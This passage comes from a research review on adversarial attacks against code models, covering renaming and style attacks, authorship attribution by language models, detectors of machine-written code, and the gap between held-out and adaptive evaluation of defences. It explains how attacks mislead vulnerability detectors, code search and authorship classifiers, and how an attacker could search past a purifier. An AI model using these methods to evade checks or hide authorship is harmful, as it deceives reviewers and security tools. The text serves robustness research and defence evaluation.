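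Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the drop in repair rate from vulnerability detection. For RNNS, 60 repairs out of 87 give a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 78%, far below the 99.50% on vulnerability detection. ALERT's smaller sample, 20 out of 26, gives a wider interval of about 58% to 89%, which is still below the 97.27% on vulnerability detection.

The small effect of the new attack is less certain. On authorship, RNNS's success rate is 1.8 points below MHM's, but with so few programs the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points. These results are also compatible with an unfamiliar attack having a success rate ten points higher than a familiar one.

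### What happens to files that nobody attacked?

The most important missing number is CodeBERT's accuracy on unattacked authorship files after EP-Shield has repaired them. If repair erases style, the effect should be clearest on these files, because there is no attack to undo and any change in accuracy comes from the repair.

A rough calculation shows that the benefit of running EP-Shield on every file depends on how often it spoils correct answers. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, RNNS misled CodeBERT on 80 of the 109 files it had attributed correctly. Suppose EP-Shield repairs 69% of those 80, or about 55. If it also spoils 5% of the answers that were right without it, it corrects more answers than it spoils once more than about 9% of files come from attackers. If it spoils 20%, that threshold rises to about 31%.

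EP-Shield's scoring step is supposed to prevent this damage by leaving natural-looking programs alone, but Mu and colleagues measured false alarms only on the other three tasks. The rate could easily be higher for contest programs, because contestants write in a hurry and often choose names that an experienced programmer would avoid elsewhere. A purifier that flagged such names would repair files whose style it should preserve.

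Mu and colleagues also don't say which attacks supplied the examples for training the adversarial baseline for authorship, how many examples they used, or whether RNNS was one of the attacks. These choices can make a large difference. Zhang and colleagues ran fresh attacks on two versions of CodeBERT that had received different adversarial training for authorship. One was an existing model trained on ALERT's examples, and they trained the other on RNNS's examples with a contrastive method.

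| CodeBERT on authorship | RNNS success | MHM success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 73.39% | 64.70% |
| Trained on ALERT's examples | 51.88% | 43.26% |
| Contrastive training on RNNS's examples | 19.81% | 23.58% |

MHM was an unseen attack for both defended models, and the contrastive one cut its success rate by almost two thirds. That model was also more accurate on unaltered files than the undefended one, at 90.62% compared with 82.57%. The attack success rates come from fresh searches, while EP-Shield's repair rates come from stored examples, so they can't be compared directly. But the results suggest that retraining for authorship might work considerably better than the baseline that EP-Shield beat.

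## Do the findings hold for large language models?

Most of the victim models studied so far have roughly a hundred million parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts in training. General-purpose language models such as GPT-4 have billions and can follow written instructions. Han and colleagues also tried ENBECOME on StarCoder and CodeLlama, which are closer to that size. A company that rents a general-purpose model usually can't change its parameters, which rules out defences like SPACE and RoPGen. It can still rewrite the prompt or clean up the code before the model receives it.

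The evidence on large models is patchy. Edits designed to mislead a small model mislead large models less often than they mislead the small one. But large models are bad at recognising who wrote a piece of code after someone has restyled it. Detectors that separate human from machine-written code almost perfectly on familiar data can do no better than guessing on new kinds of program.

### Edits borrowed from a small model

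Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), who are not the RNNS team, ran an early test in *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*. They attacked a network with 48 million parameters that predicts a Python function's name from its body. They used the network's gradients to choose up to five places to edit, and made the same kinds of edit as in the CLAWSAT experiments, such as renaming and inserting print statements. They then gave five language models the original and altered versions of 1,000 of the functions and asked each model to pick the right name from a list of 500.

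| Model | Originals named correctly | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The small network | 100% (by selection) | 44.76% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.7% | 29.49% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 47.4% | 25.11% |
| Claude 2 | 59.6% | 22.99% |
| GPT-4 | 67.0% | 21.04% |

The success rates cover only functions that the model named correctly before the attack. The fifth model, CodeLlama-7B, named 9% of the unmodified functions correctly, mostly because it gave long explanations instead of a name, so its results mean little.

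The attack made GPT-4 fail on about 21% of the inputs it had answered correctly, even though the attacker never queried GPT-4. A search aimed at GPT-4 would probably do more damage. But some of these failures may have little to do with the attack. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the wording of the prompt, GPT-4 got about 8% of the original inputs it had previously answered correctly wrong. A control with random, harmless edits would have shown how much of the 21% was ordinary instability.

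### Defences written into the prompt

The same team tried four ways of protecting the models by adding to the prompt. The first shows the model a few altered functions with their correct names. The second tells it to remove false branches and print statements before answering. GPT-4 wrote the instructions for the other two, one from pairs of original and altered functions and the other after being told in advance what edits the attacker makes.

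The table gives the attack success rate, followed by the share of previously correct originals that the model now gets wrong.

| Defence | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.49% / 0% | 21.04% / 0% |
| Altered examples in the prompt | 30.15% / 6.43% | 14.63% / 8.06% |
| Hand-written instruction | 24.71% / 7.41% | 16.57% / 8.21% |
| GPT-4's instruction, from pairs | 10.48% / 10.29% | 4.30% / 4.60% |
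| GPT-4's instruction, edits known | 6.07% / 5.70% | 3.86% / 5.04% |

With either instruction written by GPT-4, both models make about as many mistakes on attacked functions as on untouched ones, so the attack no longer has a measurable effect. The remaining errors are a side effect of the new prompt.

Defending a large language model can substantially reduce its accuracy on unmodified code. The hand-written instruction lowered the attack's success against Claude Instant from 25.11% to 19.20%, but it also made the model misname 20.25% of the original functions it had previously named correctly. Among such functions, the instruction prevents more errors than it causes only if attackers supply over three quarters of them.

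None of this tests an unseen attack. Zhang and colleagues assume that the defender knows which edits to expect, and their examples came from the attack they tested. The instruction that GPT-4 derived from pairs, to remove unnecessary lines, is fairly general. It might well work on other kinds of inserted code, but it doesn't mention renaming, which is all that ALERT and RNNS do. An attacker who knew the prompt could also insert code that appears to serve a purpose.

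Letting the models answer "I don't know" was not a substitute for a defence. GPT-3.5 gave that answer for 83.20% of the attacked functions but also for 27.8% of the original ones, while GPT-4 never gave it for either.

### Newer models and vulnerability detection

All five of those models are long out of date. Altered code can still cause trouble for newer ones, and GPT-4.1 failed to translate some obfuscated programs in Wen and colleagues' 2026 experiments. But translation and function naming are poor guides to vulnerability detection. A misleading variable name can easily suggest the wrong name for a function, but a missing bounds check is still missing after the variables are renamed. A model might notice that if it works through the code step by step, but might not if it judges by general appearance.

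Attacks on vulnerability detectors have meanwhile become stronger. *HogVul* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) combines renaming with structural edits. The attack keeps a group of candidate programs, each with a different set of names, and moves each one towards both its own best version so far and the best version in the group. If the victim model's confidence stops falling, the attack keeps the best names and switches to structural edits, such as turning a `while` loop into a `for` loop. Its average success rate is 26.05% higher than that of earlier attacks.

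However, the victim models are again CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5. HogVul is evidence that a detector's resistance to ALERT is a poor guide to its resistance to a better search, but it doesn't show how a large model would do. Cost is one obstacle to testing this, because such searches can take thousands of queries per program. Zhang and colleagues gave the same reason for not attacking the large models directly.

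### Asking a language model who wrote a program

The evidence is better for authorship attribution. Choi and colleagues gave eight language models 200 pairs of C++ programs from Google Code Jam and asked whether the same person had written both. Half the pairs had one author and half had two, and the programs in each pair always solved different problems. The models had no training for this task and received no examples. The short prompt contained only the question, the medium one added the kinds of evidence to consider, and the long one listed ten features, from naming habits to typical errors.

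GPT-4o was right on 88.5% of the pairs with its best prompt, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was right on 89.0%. Guessing would give 50%. The smaller models did much worse. Llama 2 7B, for instance, answered "same author" almost every time.

Picking one author from hundreds is harder than checking a pair, and 500 reference programs would not fit into a prompt. Choi and colleagues therefore ran a tournament. They split 500 GitHub authors into groups of at most 12, with one reference file per author, and asked the model which file was closest in style to the unknown program. The winners went on to the next round, so the field shrank from 500 to 42, then 4, then 1. With GPT-4o, the right author survived the first round 91% of the time and the second 77.3%, and won 66% of the time, compared with 65% for Gemini. Each attribution cost about $1.60.

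A tournament can add a new author from a single file, whereas the trained classifiers that RoPGen protects need several files per author and must be retrained whenever the author list changes. But a tournament can go wrong in any round, so an attacker who restyles a program would have three chances to get its real author eliminated. Choi and colleagues tested attacks only on pairs.

### Restyled programs, with and without a warning

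For those tests, they altered one program in each pair, using the tree search of Quiring and colleagues or the style attack from RoPGen. The attack made the program look like someone else's work in same-author pairs, and like the other author's work in different-author pairs. The programs came from the same 204 Code Jam authors as in the earlier experiments.

Each cell in the table gives GPT-4o's accuracy on same-author pairs, then on different-author pairs, then overall.

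| Programs | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 84% / 92% / 88.0% | 94% / 76% / 85.0% |
| Tree search | 32% / 88% / 60.0% | 56% / 75% / 65.5% |
| Tree search, with a warning | 46% / 84% / 65.0% | 59% / 81% / 70.0% |
| Style attack | 31% / 87% / 59.0% | 44% / 74% / 59.0% |

Attacks on GPT-4o worked well when they hid who wrote the code but hardly at all when they imitated another programmer, so it would be easier to escape detection than to frame a colleague. With the short prompt, the tree search cut the share of same-author pairs that GPT-4o recognised from 84% to 32%. But when one programmer's code was altered to imitate another's, GPT-4o was still almost as likely to say that the authors differed as it was for unaltered code.

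Gemini did worse. It recognised at most 32% of the altered same-author pairs and answered "different" to most of the others, which kept its overall accuracy between 53.5% and 60.0%.

Choi and colleagues conclude that language models resist these attacks better than trained classifiers do. They treat GPT-4o's 65.5% accuracy as an attack success rate of 34.5% and compare it with rates of 77% to 95% in the original papers. The comparison is unfair to the classifiers, which have to choose among 204 authors, while GPT-4o judges pairs and could get half of them right by guessing. The classifiers were also easier to attack because the tree search chose its edits by querying them. Choi and colleagues don't mention running the search against GPT-4o.

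The warning told the models that someone might have altered the code to disguise its style, and asked them to concentrate on traits that would survive such changes. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' instructions, it listed no specific edits, so it comes closer to a defence against unseen attacks. Averaged over the three prompts, it had a modest effect, raising GPT-4o's accuracy under the tree search from 62% to 66%. The best single result, 70%, represents a gain of nine correct answers out of 200, which could be partly luck.

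With the short prompt, much of the gain came from GPT-4o answering "same author" more often. It got 14 more same-author pairs right and 4 more different-author pairs wrong. Against the style attack, the warning barely changed accuracy, which went from 59.0% to 58.0% with the short prompt and from 56.0% to 56.5% with the medium one.

### Other languages, and authors who are not on the list

The same short prompt also worked on Java. GPT-4o judged 92% of Java pairs correctly and Gemini 85%. In a tournament with 686 Java authors on GitHub, GPT-4o found the right author 68.7% of the time, slightly more often than in C++, but Gemini dropped to 50.0%. These results show that the models' ability to attribute authorship carries over to a second language. Choi and colleagues ran no attacks on Java, so we don't know whether the resistance to attacks carries over too.

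In another Java test, GPT-4o received sample files from a few candidate authors and had to say which of them had written a program, or that none had. When the real author was among the candidates, it was right at least 98% of the time. When the real author was missing, it wrongly named a candidate in 82% to 91% of cases. Gemini made this mistake in 33% to 57% of cases.

### Had the models seen the contest files before?

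The Code Jam files are public, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have trained on them and learned some of the programmers' habits. A good score on unaltered pairs could therefore partly reflect memory.

To guard against this, they collected the GitHub files for the tournaments from repositories with commits between May and October 2024, and ran the tests that November. The 66% for C++ is therefore harder to explain by memorisation. But the reference file and the unknown program could come from the same project, a usual flaw of GitHub data, because each repository had a single contributor and more than eight C++ files. Some of these programmers had probably also published older code that the models were trained on.

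The results under attack come only from the contest files, where memorisation is the greater concern. Memorisation would probably have made GPT-4o look more robust than it is, since a memorised solution may still be recognisable after a few edits. The low scores on hidden authors suggest that it didn't help much.

### Did a person write this?

A newer attribution task is to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a program. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) advertised a public competition on it, *SemEval-2026 Task 13*, citing worries about academic integrity, hiring tests and software security. The training data consists of 500,000 solutions to algorithmic problems, written in Python, Java and C++. According to *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), which describes one entry, the test adds five languages (Go, PHP, C#, C and JavaScript) and two domains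 (research code and production code) that are not in the training data.

*Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken, 2026) fine-tuned three sizes of the Qwen language model to output a single 0 or 1 indicating whether a human or a machine wrote the code. The competition scores systems by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the human and machine classes.

| Model | Familiar data | Held-out test |
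|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, fine-tuned | 0.996 | 0.789 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 0.994 | 0.760 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 0.991 | 0.450 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, no fine-tuning | 0.672 | 0.591 |
| Qwen3-8B, no fine-tuning | 0.523 | 0.436 |

The three fine-tuned models score nearly the same on familiar data, but the smallest model's score falls by more than half on the held-out test, where fine-tuning barely helped it. Berdichevsky and colleagues also found that training for longer, or at a higher learning rate, raised scores on familiar data and lowered them on the held-out test. They think larger models keep more of their general knowledge during fine-tuning.

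Size alone doesn't explain who did well, however. Skurla, Macko and Simko (*mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, 2026) scored 0.698 with Gemma-3-27B, 0.644 with the seven-billion-parameter CodeGemma and only 0.564 with CodeLlama-70B. Ispas and Nisioi (*Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, 2026) came sixth of 81 teams with 0.737, using CodeBERT and three other small code models. In training, they repeatedly left out one programming language to see how well their models performed without it.

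*UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) reports 0.845 for a single small model, UniXcoder, but that score is doubtful. The paper's precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 85%, but it reports 89.2%. The same figures imply that half of the test programs are machine-written, which doesn't fit the other evidence about the test set.

### Unfamiliar code looks machine-written

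Part of that evidence comes from *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026), a two-million-program benchmark by some of the competition's organisers. It separates the effect of a new language from that of a new domain, using macro-F1 scores averaged over its detectors.

| | Familiar language | New language |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic code | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Research and production code | 0.20 | 0.21 |

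A new domain lowers detectors' scores far more than a new language does, and changing the language as well as the domain makes no further difference. The best of the six neural detectors scored 0.341 on the whole test, while random guessing would score 0.457. Detectors can do worse than chance because about 78% of the test programs are human-written and the detectors often misclassify them as machine-written.

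*Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (G, M and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with CodeBERT. The detector's F1 fell from 0.9935 on training data to 0.3532 on the held-out test. It caught 87.89% of the machine-written programs, but only 22.10% of the programs it flagged were machine-written. If the competition's test set has the same mix as *AICD Bench*, the detector must also have flagged about 87% of the human-written programs, so its answers gave practically no information about whether a program was machine-written.

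Skurla and colleagues used a crude remedy to raise Gemma's score from 0.480 to 0.698, accepting the answer "machine" only when the model gave it with full confidence. They had also used a sample of the test data to decide when to stop training, as the rules allowed, so the new languages and domains were not completely unseen.

Large models that had not been fine-tuned for the task did better than the small trained ones. On a 5% sample of the *AICD Bench* test, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.623 when asked to reason step by step. It had not been trained to identify human-written code from algorithmic examples, so its judgements were not tied to that narrow kind of code. A score of 0.623 is still far too low to justify accusing a student of cheating.

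New generators may be easier to handle than new domains. Orel and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, CodeMirage, on which fine-tuned models scored above 0.80 on programs written by unfamiliar language models.

### Which model wrote this?

Identifying which family of models wrote a program, such as Qwen or Llama, is much harder than telling whether a human or a machine wrote it. In the competition, Ispas and Nisioi scored 0.422 on this task, and Skurla and colleagues scored 0.396. Random guessing among the 11 classes would score about 0.09. The test included new models from families that appeared in training.

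*AICD Bench* measures the effect of those new models separately. Its detectors averaged 0.149 on generators that were in the training data and 0.046, no better than guessing, on new generators from the same families. The best detector, ModernBERT, recognised 99.6% of human programs and 80.7% of OpenAI's, but only 7.0% of DeepSeek's. The OpenAI class contained only two closely related models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so the detector may have learned features specific to those two rather than features of the whole family.

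This failure would not show up in plain accuracy. Chauhan and Nur point out that 88.4% of the competition's training programs for this task are human-written, so a system that always answered "human" would be 88.4% accurate on them without identifying any model.

### When a language model rewrites a person's code

Many programs are now written partly by programmers and partly by language models. Orel and colleagues trained detectors to separate four classes of code: human, machine, hybrid (human programs that a model has completed or rewritten), and machine code designed to pass as human.

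ModernBERT labelled 58.1% of the hybrid programs as fully machine-written, 39.1% as hybrid and 2.2% as human. Most of its errors involved programs from the Swallow Code collection, which Llama 3.3 70B produced by rewriting human code. The share labelled as machine-written is therefore probably higher than 58.1% for complete rewrites. Swallow Code was absent from the training data, which may explain some of the errors. But unfamiliarity alone wouldn't explain why ModernBERT mislabelled hybrid programs as machine-written far more often than as human.

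Rewriting thus seems to remove most of the signs that a human wrote a program. The finer signs of a particular person probably survive no better, though Orel and colleagues didn't test that. A direct test would be to have a language model rewrite the 204 Code Jam authors' files, then check whether a RoPGen-trained classifier can still identify who wrote each one.

Such a rewrite is much simpler than a tree search for someone who wants to hide their authorship. It needs no access to the classifier and can change names, layout and structure all at once. But the rewritten program must still work, and many of the LeetCode solutions that GPT-4 edited for Dipongkor and colleagues did not.

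## What does success against an unseen attack show about robustness?

A held-out attack can prove that a defended model is vulnerable, but not that it is robust. Held-out tests are still worth running because they take little effort and many defences fail them. A defence that passes needs a harder test, in which the attack searches for new examples with the defence in place. In one 2026 study, fine-tuning removed 90% of an attack's effect when the researchers replayed stored examples, but only 13% when they ran the same attack again on the fine-tuned model.

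### How a defence can stop three attacks and still be weak

Robust accuracy counts a program only if the model is right on every member of S(x), and S(x) is very large. ALERT keeps 30 candidate names for each variable, so there are 31⁶ ways to name the variables in a six-variable program, or about 888 million, counting the original names and ignoring clashes. ALERT makes roughly 2,000 queries per program on clone detection, so it would try about one version in 440,000.

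Random sampling doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker needs only one version that misleads the model. If a tester draws 3,000 versions at random and the model gets them all right, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all versions mislead it, because (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But with 888 million versions, there could still be up to 888,000 adversarial examples.

In a made-up case with smaller numbers, a defended model gets all 1,000 unaltered test programs right. Each program has 10,000 equivalent versions. For 800 of the programs, exactly one version misleads the model, and for the other 200 none does. Three known attacks each try 500 versions of every program. No two attacks try the same version, and none is better than chance at finding the misleading one. Each attack finds it for about 5% of the 800 programs, or 40.

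| Measure | Programs still right | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under any one of the attacks | 960 of 1,000 | 96% |
| Accuracy under all three together | 880 of 1,000 | 88% |
| Robust accuracy | 200 of 1,000 | 20% |

A fourth attack that used the model's confidence to find the bad versions could lower accuracy to 20%. The three earlier results would still be correct, since each is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Only an argument that covers all of S(x), such as an exact normal form or a valid certificate, can give a lower bound.

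The second row of the table is a better summary than the average of the three attacks, which is 96%. It counts an input as a failure if any of the attacks succeeds. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends running many attacks and scoring them this way for images. An attacker can also try many attacks on the same input, so averaging over attacks makes a defence look better than it is.

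In the same example, the model gives the right answer for a randomly picked version 99.992% of the time. That is the relevant figure if the only danger is that colleagues rename variables for their own reasons, but it is nearly irrelevant if someone is looking for the version the model gets wrong.

### Replaying old examples or searching again

Let f be the undefended model and g the defended one, and let a_f(x) be the program that an attack chooses when it searches against f. The three standards are

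```
stored examples:  g(a_f(x)) = y
fresh search:     g(a_g(x)) = y
robust accuracy:  g(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x)
```

The stored examples are inputs that the undefended model f gets wrong. The defended model has different weights or receives a different input, so it may well make mistakes on other examples. A defence can therefore do well on the stored examples by changing which inputs the model gets wrong, without reducing how many it gets wrong.

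When an attack is rerun on a retrained model, its search follows the new model's confidence, so it finds names that affect the new model's predictions. *XOXO* (2025), a paper on attacks against AI coding assistants, tests this on vulnerability detection. The researchers added one altered version of each training program to the training data, using a successful adversarial example where the attack had found one and otherwise the version that left the model least confident. They then reran the attack on the fine-tuned CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5+. Fine-tuning helped most with CodeT5+, where it reduced the attack's effectiveness by only 10.34 percentage points, though it also made the attack about 2.5 times less efficient. On clone detection, however, adversarial training did hold up against a fresh RNNS search.

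The published results for EP-Shield, a repair model, come from stored examples. An attacker searching against its purifier and the victim together would discard names that the purifier corrects and keep those it leaves alone or replaces badly. The purifier is also a neural network, so adding it can cause mistakes that the victim alone would not have made.

Smoothing is harder to judge, because the majority vote over altered copies of the input hides the small changes in confidence that guide an attacker's search. A fresh search may fail because it is hard to mislead the model on most of the copies, or because the search got too little information. A tester has to find out which, for example by giving the search many more queries, or the defence may seem robust only because the attack was weak.

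### Fine-tuning a code-search model

The difference between stored and fresh attacks is especially clear in code search. A search system turns the user's query and each piece of code in a collection into vectors, then returns the code whose vectors are most similar to the query's. *Vulnerable Code Search* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attacked such systems by renaming identifiers in an unrelated function until it looked relevant to a chosen query. The attack uses the gradients of CodeT5+, a small code model, to choose the new names.

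The attack is powerful. On CosQA, a set of web queries matched with Python code, the team replaced 10% of the wrong candidates for each query with attacked versions. They measured mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of one divided by the right answer's rank, scaled to a maximum of 100. MRR fell from 74.08 to 1.79 for CodeT5+, and from 87.06 to 9.52 for Voyage-code-3, a commercial model that was not used to choose the names.

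Wang and colleagues then tried to defend CodeT5+ by fine-tuning two copies. They trained one only on pairs of queries and correct code, with attacked code as the wrong answers, and the other on the same data plus ordinary CosQA training data. The table gives each version's MRR without an attack, then how much each attack raised the similarity between the query and the irrelevant code, multiplied by 100. The first attack was developed against the original CodeT5+ and the second against OASIS, another code-search model.

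| Version of CodeT5+ | MRR, no attack | Stored, from CodeT5+ | Stored, from OASIS | Fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.4 | 39.90 | 22.25 | 39.90 |
| Fine-tuned on attack data only | 34.1 | −22.70 | −15.70 | 7.14 |
| Fine-tuned on both kinds of data | 72.3 | 4.00 | 4.42 | 34.70 |

The mixed training removes 90% of the original attack's effect when tested on the stored examples, and it does not reduce search quality. But when the team computed the attack on the fine-tuned model itself, similarity rose by 34.70, only 13% less than on the original model. These new examples also misled other models, raising similarity by 29.93 on Nomic-embed-code and 22.61 on Voyage-code-3. Examples from OASIS had almost as little effect on the fine-tuned model as the stored ones, so testing with attacks borrowed from a different model would not have revealed this weakness.

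The attack method was the same throughout, and the fine-tuned model had trained on that method's output. The attacker needed only access to the new weights to defeat this defence.

Training on attack data alone reduced the effect of a fresh attack to 7.14, but it halved search quality. The negative numbers in that row are also suspicious, because renaming identifiers would not change the similarity if the model ignored names. Here, renaming lowers the similarity by 22.70, so the model has probably learned to treat the attack's typical names as a sign of a wrong answer.

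The comparison has some limits. Fine-tuning can change how widely a model spreads its vectors, so the same rise in similarity may matter more in one model than in another. Wang and colleagues don't report how far the right answers fell in the rankings when they ran new attacks on the fine-tuned models. Their attacker also has the model's weights, which users of a commercial service don't have. That access doesn't explain the 34.70, however, because the attacker had the original model's weights too.

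### Thirteen defences that had already passed adaptive tests

Research on images faced the same problem earlier. In 2017, hardly any papers on defences tested them with attacks designed for those specific defences. About a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, checked whether the better tests had produced better defences. They found ways around all thirteen defences they examined, which came from three leading machine-learning conferences, and in most cases reduced accuracy to that of an undefended model.

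Almost all of the thirteen papers included adaptive attacks, but many reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. Others made the attack so complicated that it searched badly. Tramèr and colleagues mostly succeeded with simpler attacks. They also found that several defences that added a new component to adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

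They chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so this isn't a random sample of published defences. They did report on every defence they initially selected, so none was left out for surviving. Their results also apply to adaptive tests of code models. A failed adaptive attack is still only one attack, and it gives another upper bound on robustness.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count over thirty published image defences that later work showed to be ineffective. Tramèr and colleagues had argued that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. Carlini and colleagues tested this by asking language-model agents to break 51 real defence implementations. The best agent broke 21% of them, although another agent broke 75% of a set simplified for teaching. Those models are now well out of date, so automated attacks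 may already be a practical way to test defences.

Similar failures have since appeared in defences for language models, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) concludes that fixed test sets alone can't show that a defence is robust. Adversarial training has done better than most defences. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it has withstood adaptive tests on images, but the protection doesn't carry over to attacks that make a different kind of change.

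### Choosing attacks that differ in kind

A test on unseen attacks is more informative the more those attacks differ from the ones used in training. Image researchers have developed more careful ways of choosing test attacks than code researchers have. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained image classifiers against five types of attack and tested each classifier against all five, at many strengths. Training against strong image warping made classifiers better at handling strong warping and worse at everything else.

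Much the same team then built a benchmark in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). The attacks must be diverse, they must not be near copies of the training attacks, and the tester must run each one at a wide range of strengths. The range of strengths matters because one classifier trained against small pixel changes seemed to resist warping too, until the researchers increased the warping.

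The six test attacks include fog, snow and changes to the data in a compressed picture. Each attack optimises its effect to mislead the classifier. Random snow did little harm, but optimised snow misled the classifier even with fainter flakes.

The table shows results for classifiers trained against L∞, a common attack that may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount. An attack score of 100 means that the classifier does as well against an attack as the best classifier trained against that attack.

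| Largest pixel change in training | Accuracy, no attack | Score on the familiar attack | Mean score on six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Moderate training helps against both the familiar attack and the unseen ones. Raising the training level from 4 to 16 improves the score on the familiar attack by 17 points but worsens the score on unseen attacks. Someone who tested only the familiar attack would therefore choose the model that does worse on unseen ones.

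In a 2023 revision of the benchmark, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues give a formal definition. Each attack A has its own set of allowed changes, S_A(x), and unforeseen robustness is

```
E over inputs x and attacks A of [ 1 if f(x′) = y for every x′ in S_A(x), otherwise 0 ]
```

This measure takes the worst case within each attack and then averages across attacks, which can hide large differences between them. The best model in the revised benchmark, DINOv2, averages 27.7% over eight attacks, but its accuracy ranges from 46.2% on one to 14.2% on snow. If an attacker could choose among the eight for each picture, the model's accuracy would be at most 14.2%.

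Defenders in this benchmark may not train on the test attacks, but the tester runs each attack from scratch on every model, with full access to its weights. A test can therefore combine held-out attacks with a fresh search against each model, and the most informative test does both. Most tests on code have done only one.

For code, testing a defence on attacks that differ in kind means leaving a whole family of edits out of its training. A defence trained on renaming and loop changes could be tested on inserted code or reordered statements, for example. Mu and colleagues' test on RNNS doesn't meet that standard, because they had trained EP-Shield on other renaming attacks. It would also help to score the defence against a model trained on the unseen attack, as the image researchers did. If the defence repairs 70% of the attack's examples, it has done nearly as well as a model that repairs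 75%, but much worse than one that repairs 99%.

Other parts of the image work don't carry over.

- Images have a natural measure of strength, such as the largest change to a pixel. Programs don't. A tester can vary the number of renamed variables or the number of edits, but renaming one important variable may do more damage than renaming five others.
- All the image attacks follow gradients through continuous values. Searching over discrete names is harder, so a failed attack on a code model is weaker evidence of robustness.
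- A large change to an image usually changes what it shows, while a program can change almost beyond recognition and still do the same thing.

There may also be no single model that resists every kind of edit. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves, for a simplified classification problem, that resisting small pixel noise and resisting small shifts of the image are nearly incompatible. One feature is reliable but easy to move, so a classifier that relies on it fails when the image shifts. The other features stay useful after a shift, but they are weak, so a classifier that relies on them fails under noise. Something similar could happen with code if a model that learns to ignore names comes to depend more on structure. The proof doesn't cover programs, and the experiments on code models haven't tested this directly.

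### Why bother with held-out tests?

Held-out tests, which replay old attacks, are useful even if a fresh search is the better test, because they take much less computing time. A team can generate a set of adversarial examples once and reuse it on any number of defences, whereas a tree search against an authorship model took about 40 minutes per program. Failure on a held-out test is also conclusive. A defence that has memorised the inserted lines or odd names of one attack will often do badly when those change, and then no one needs to design an adaptive attack to show that it isn't robust.

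Stored examples also make comparisons fairer in one respect, because every defence faces the same programs. The result of an adaptive attack depends partly on the attacker's effort and skill, and a team testing its own defence has little incentive to try hard to break it.

Many real attackers won't know about the defence. Someone who hides a vulnerability in a contribution to a public project may not know which checker will scan it, or be able to query that checker thousands of times. The realistic threat from such an attacker is an example made on a freely available model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes non-adaptive tests as a useful baseline, but warns that they miss attackers who optimise against the defence in use.

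Attackers may not stay unaware of a defence for long. In the 2019 benchmark paper, Kang and colleagues give the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their adverts to defeat ad blockers trained on earlier adverts. Attackers would probably try to defeat a popular code checker in a similar way, particularly if they could buy a copy and experiment on it in private.

Reporting results for several levels of attacker knowledge would help. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) compares an attacker who doesn't know about the defence with one who knows how it works but can't see its weights and gets at most ten rounds of queries. Similar limits would suit evaluations of code models, because an attacker with ten queries may pose a very different risk from one with ten thousand.

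### Do the altered programs still work?

A wrong answer on x′ proves a weakness only if x′ belongs to S(x). If the edit broke the program or changed what it does, the original label may no longer apply, so the attack may not have succeeded.

Among the experiments on code models, Duan and colleagues checked their altered programs most thoroughly. Their Strike attack has a language model rewrite parts of a program. They first checked the syntax automatically. Renaming passed 99.58% of the time, while replacing control structures passed 92.64% of the time, with 1.83% failing and 5.53% unclear. To test behaviour, they ran each original program three times and kept only those that gave consistent results. They then put the altered functions back into complete programs, compiled them and compared their behaviour with that of the originals. Between 98.4% and 98.8% of the programs they could test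 behaved as before.

Only about 88% of the programs could be tested. For CodeBERT, this was 1,538 of 1,742, and the attack succeeded on 97.57% of those while preserving the program's behaviour. Even if every attack on the untested programs was invalid, the attack would still have succeeded on about 86% of all 1,742. The conclusion therefore seems safe, provided the data really came from Juliet, which is in some doubt.

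Running two versions of a program can't prove that they're equivalent, and isolated functions that don't compile alone can't be run. For clone detection and summarisation, Duan and colleagues had to rely on syntax checks, similarity scores and human ratings, and they don't claim equivalence.

Even renaming a method can break code elsewhere in a project. One of Wang and colleagues' code-search examples renames a method called `write_fits`. The method still works, but any code that calls it by its old name will fail. This is a problem for an attacker who edits a working project, but not for one who adds a new file to a public collection, because no existing code calls the new file.

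### Do they look natural, and are the labels right?

Whether an attack needs natural names depends on who will read the code. An automatic checker may accept a name like `wrapsosh`, but a human reviewer would probably question it. Adversarial examples with unnatural names therefore still count against a checker that runs without human review.

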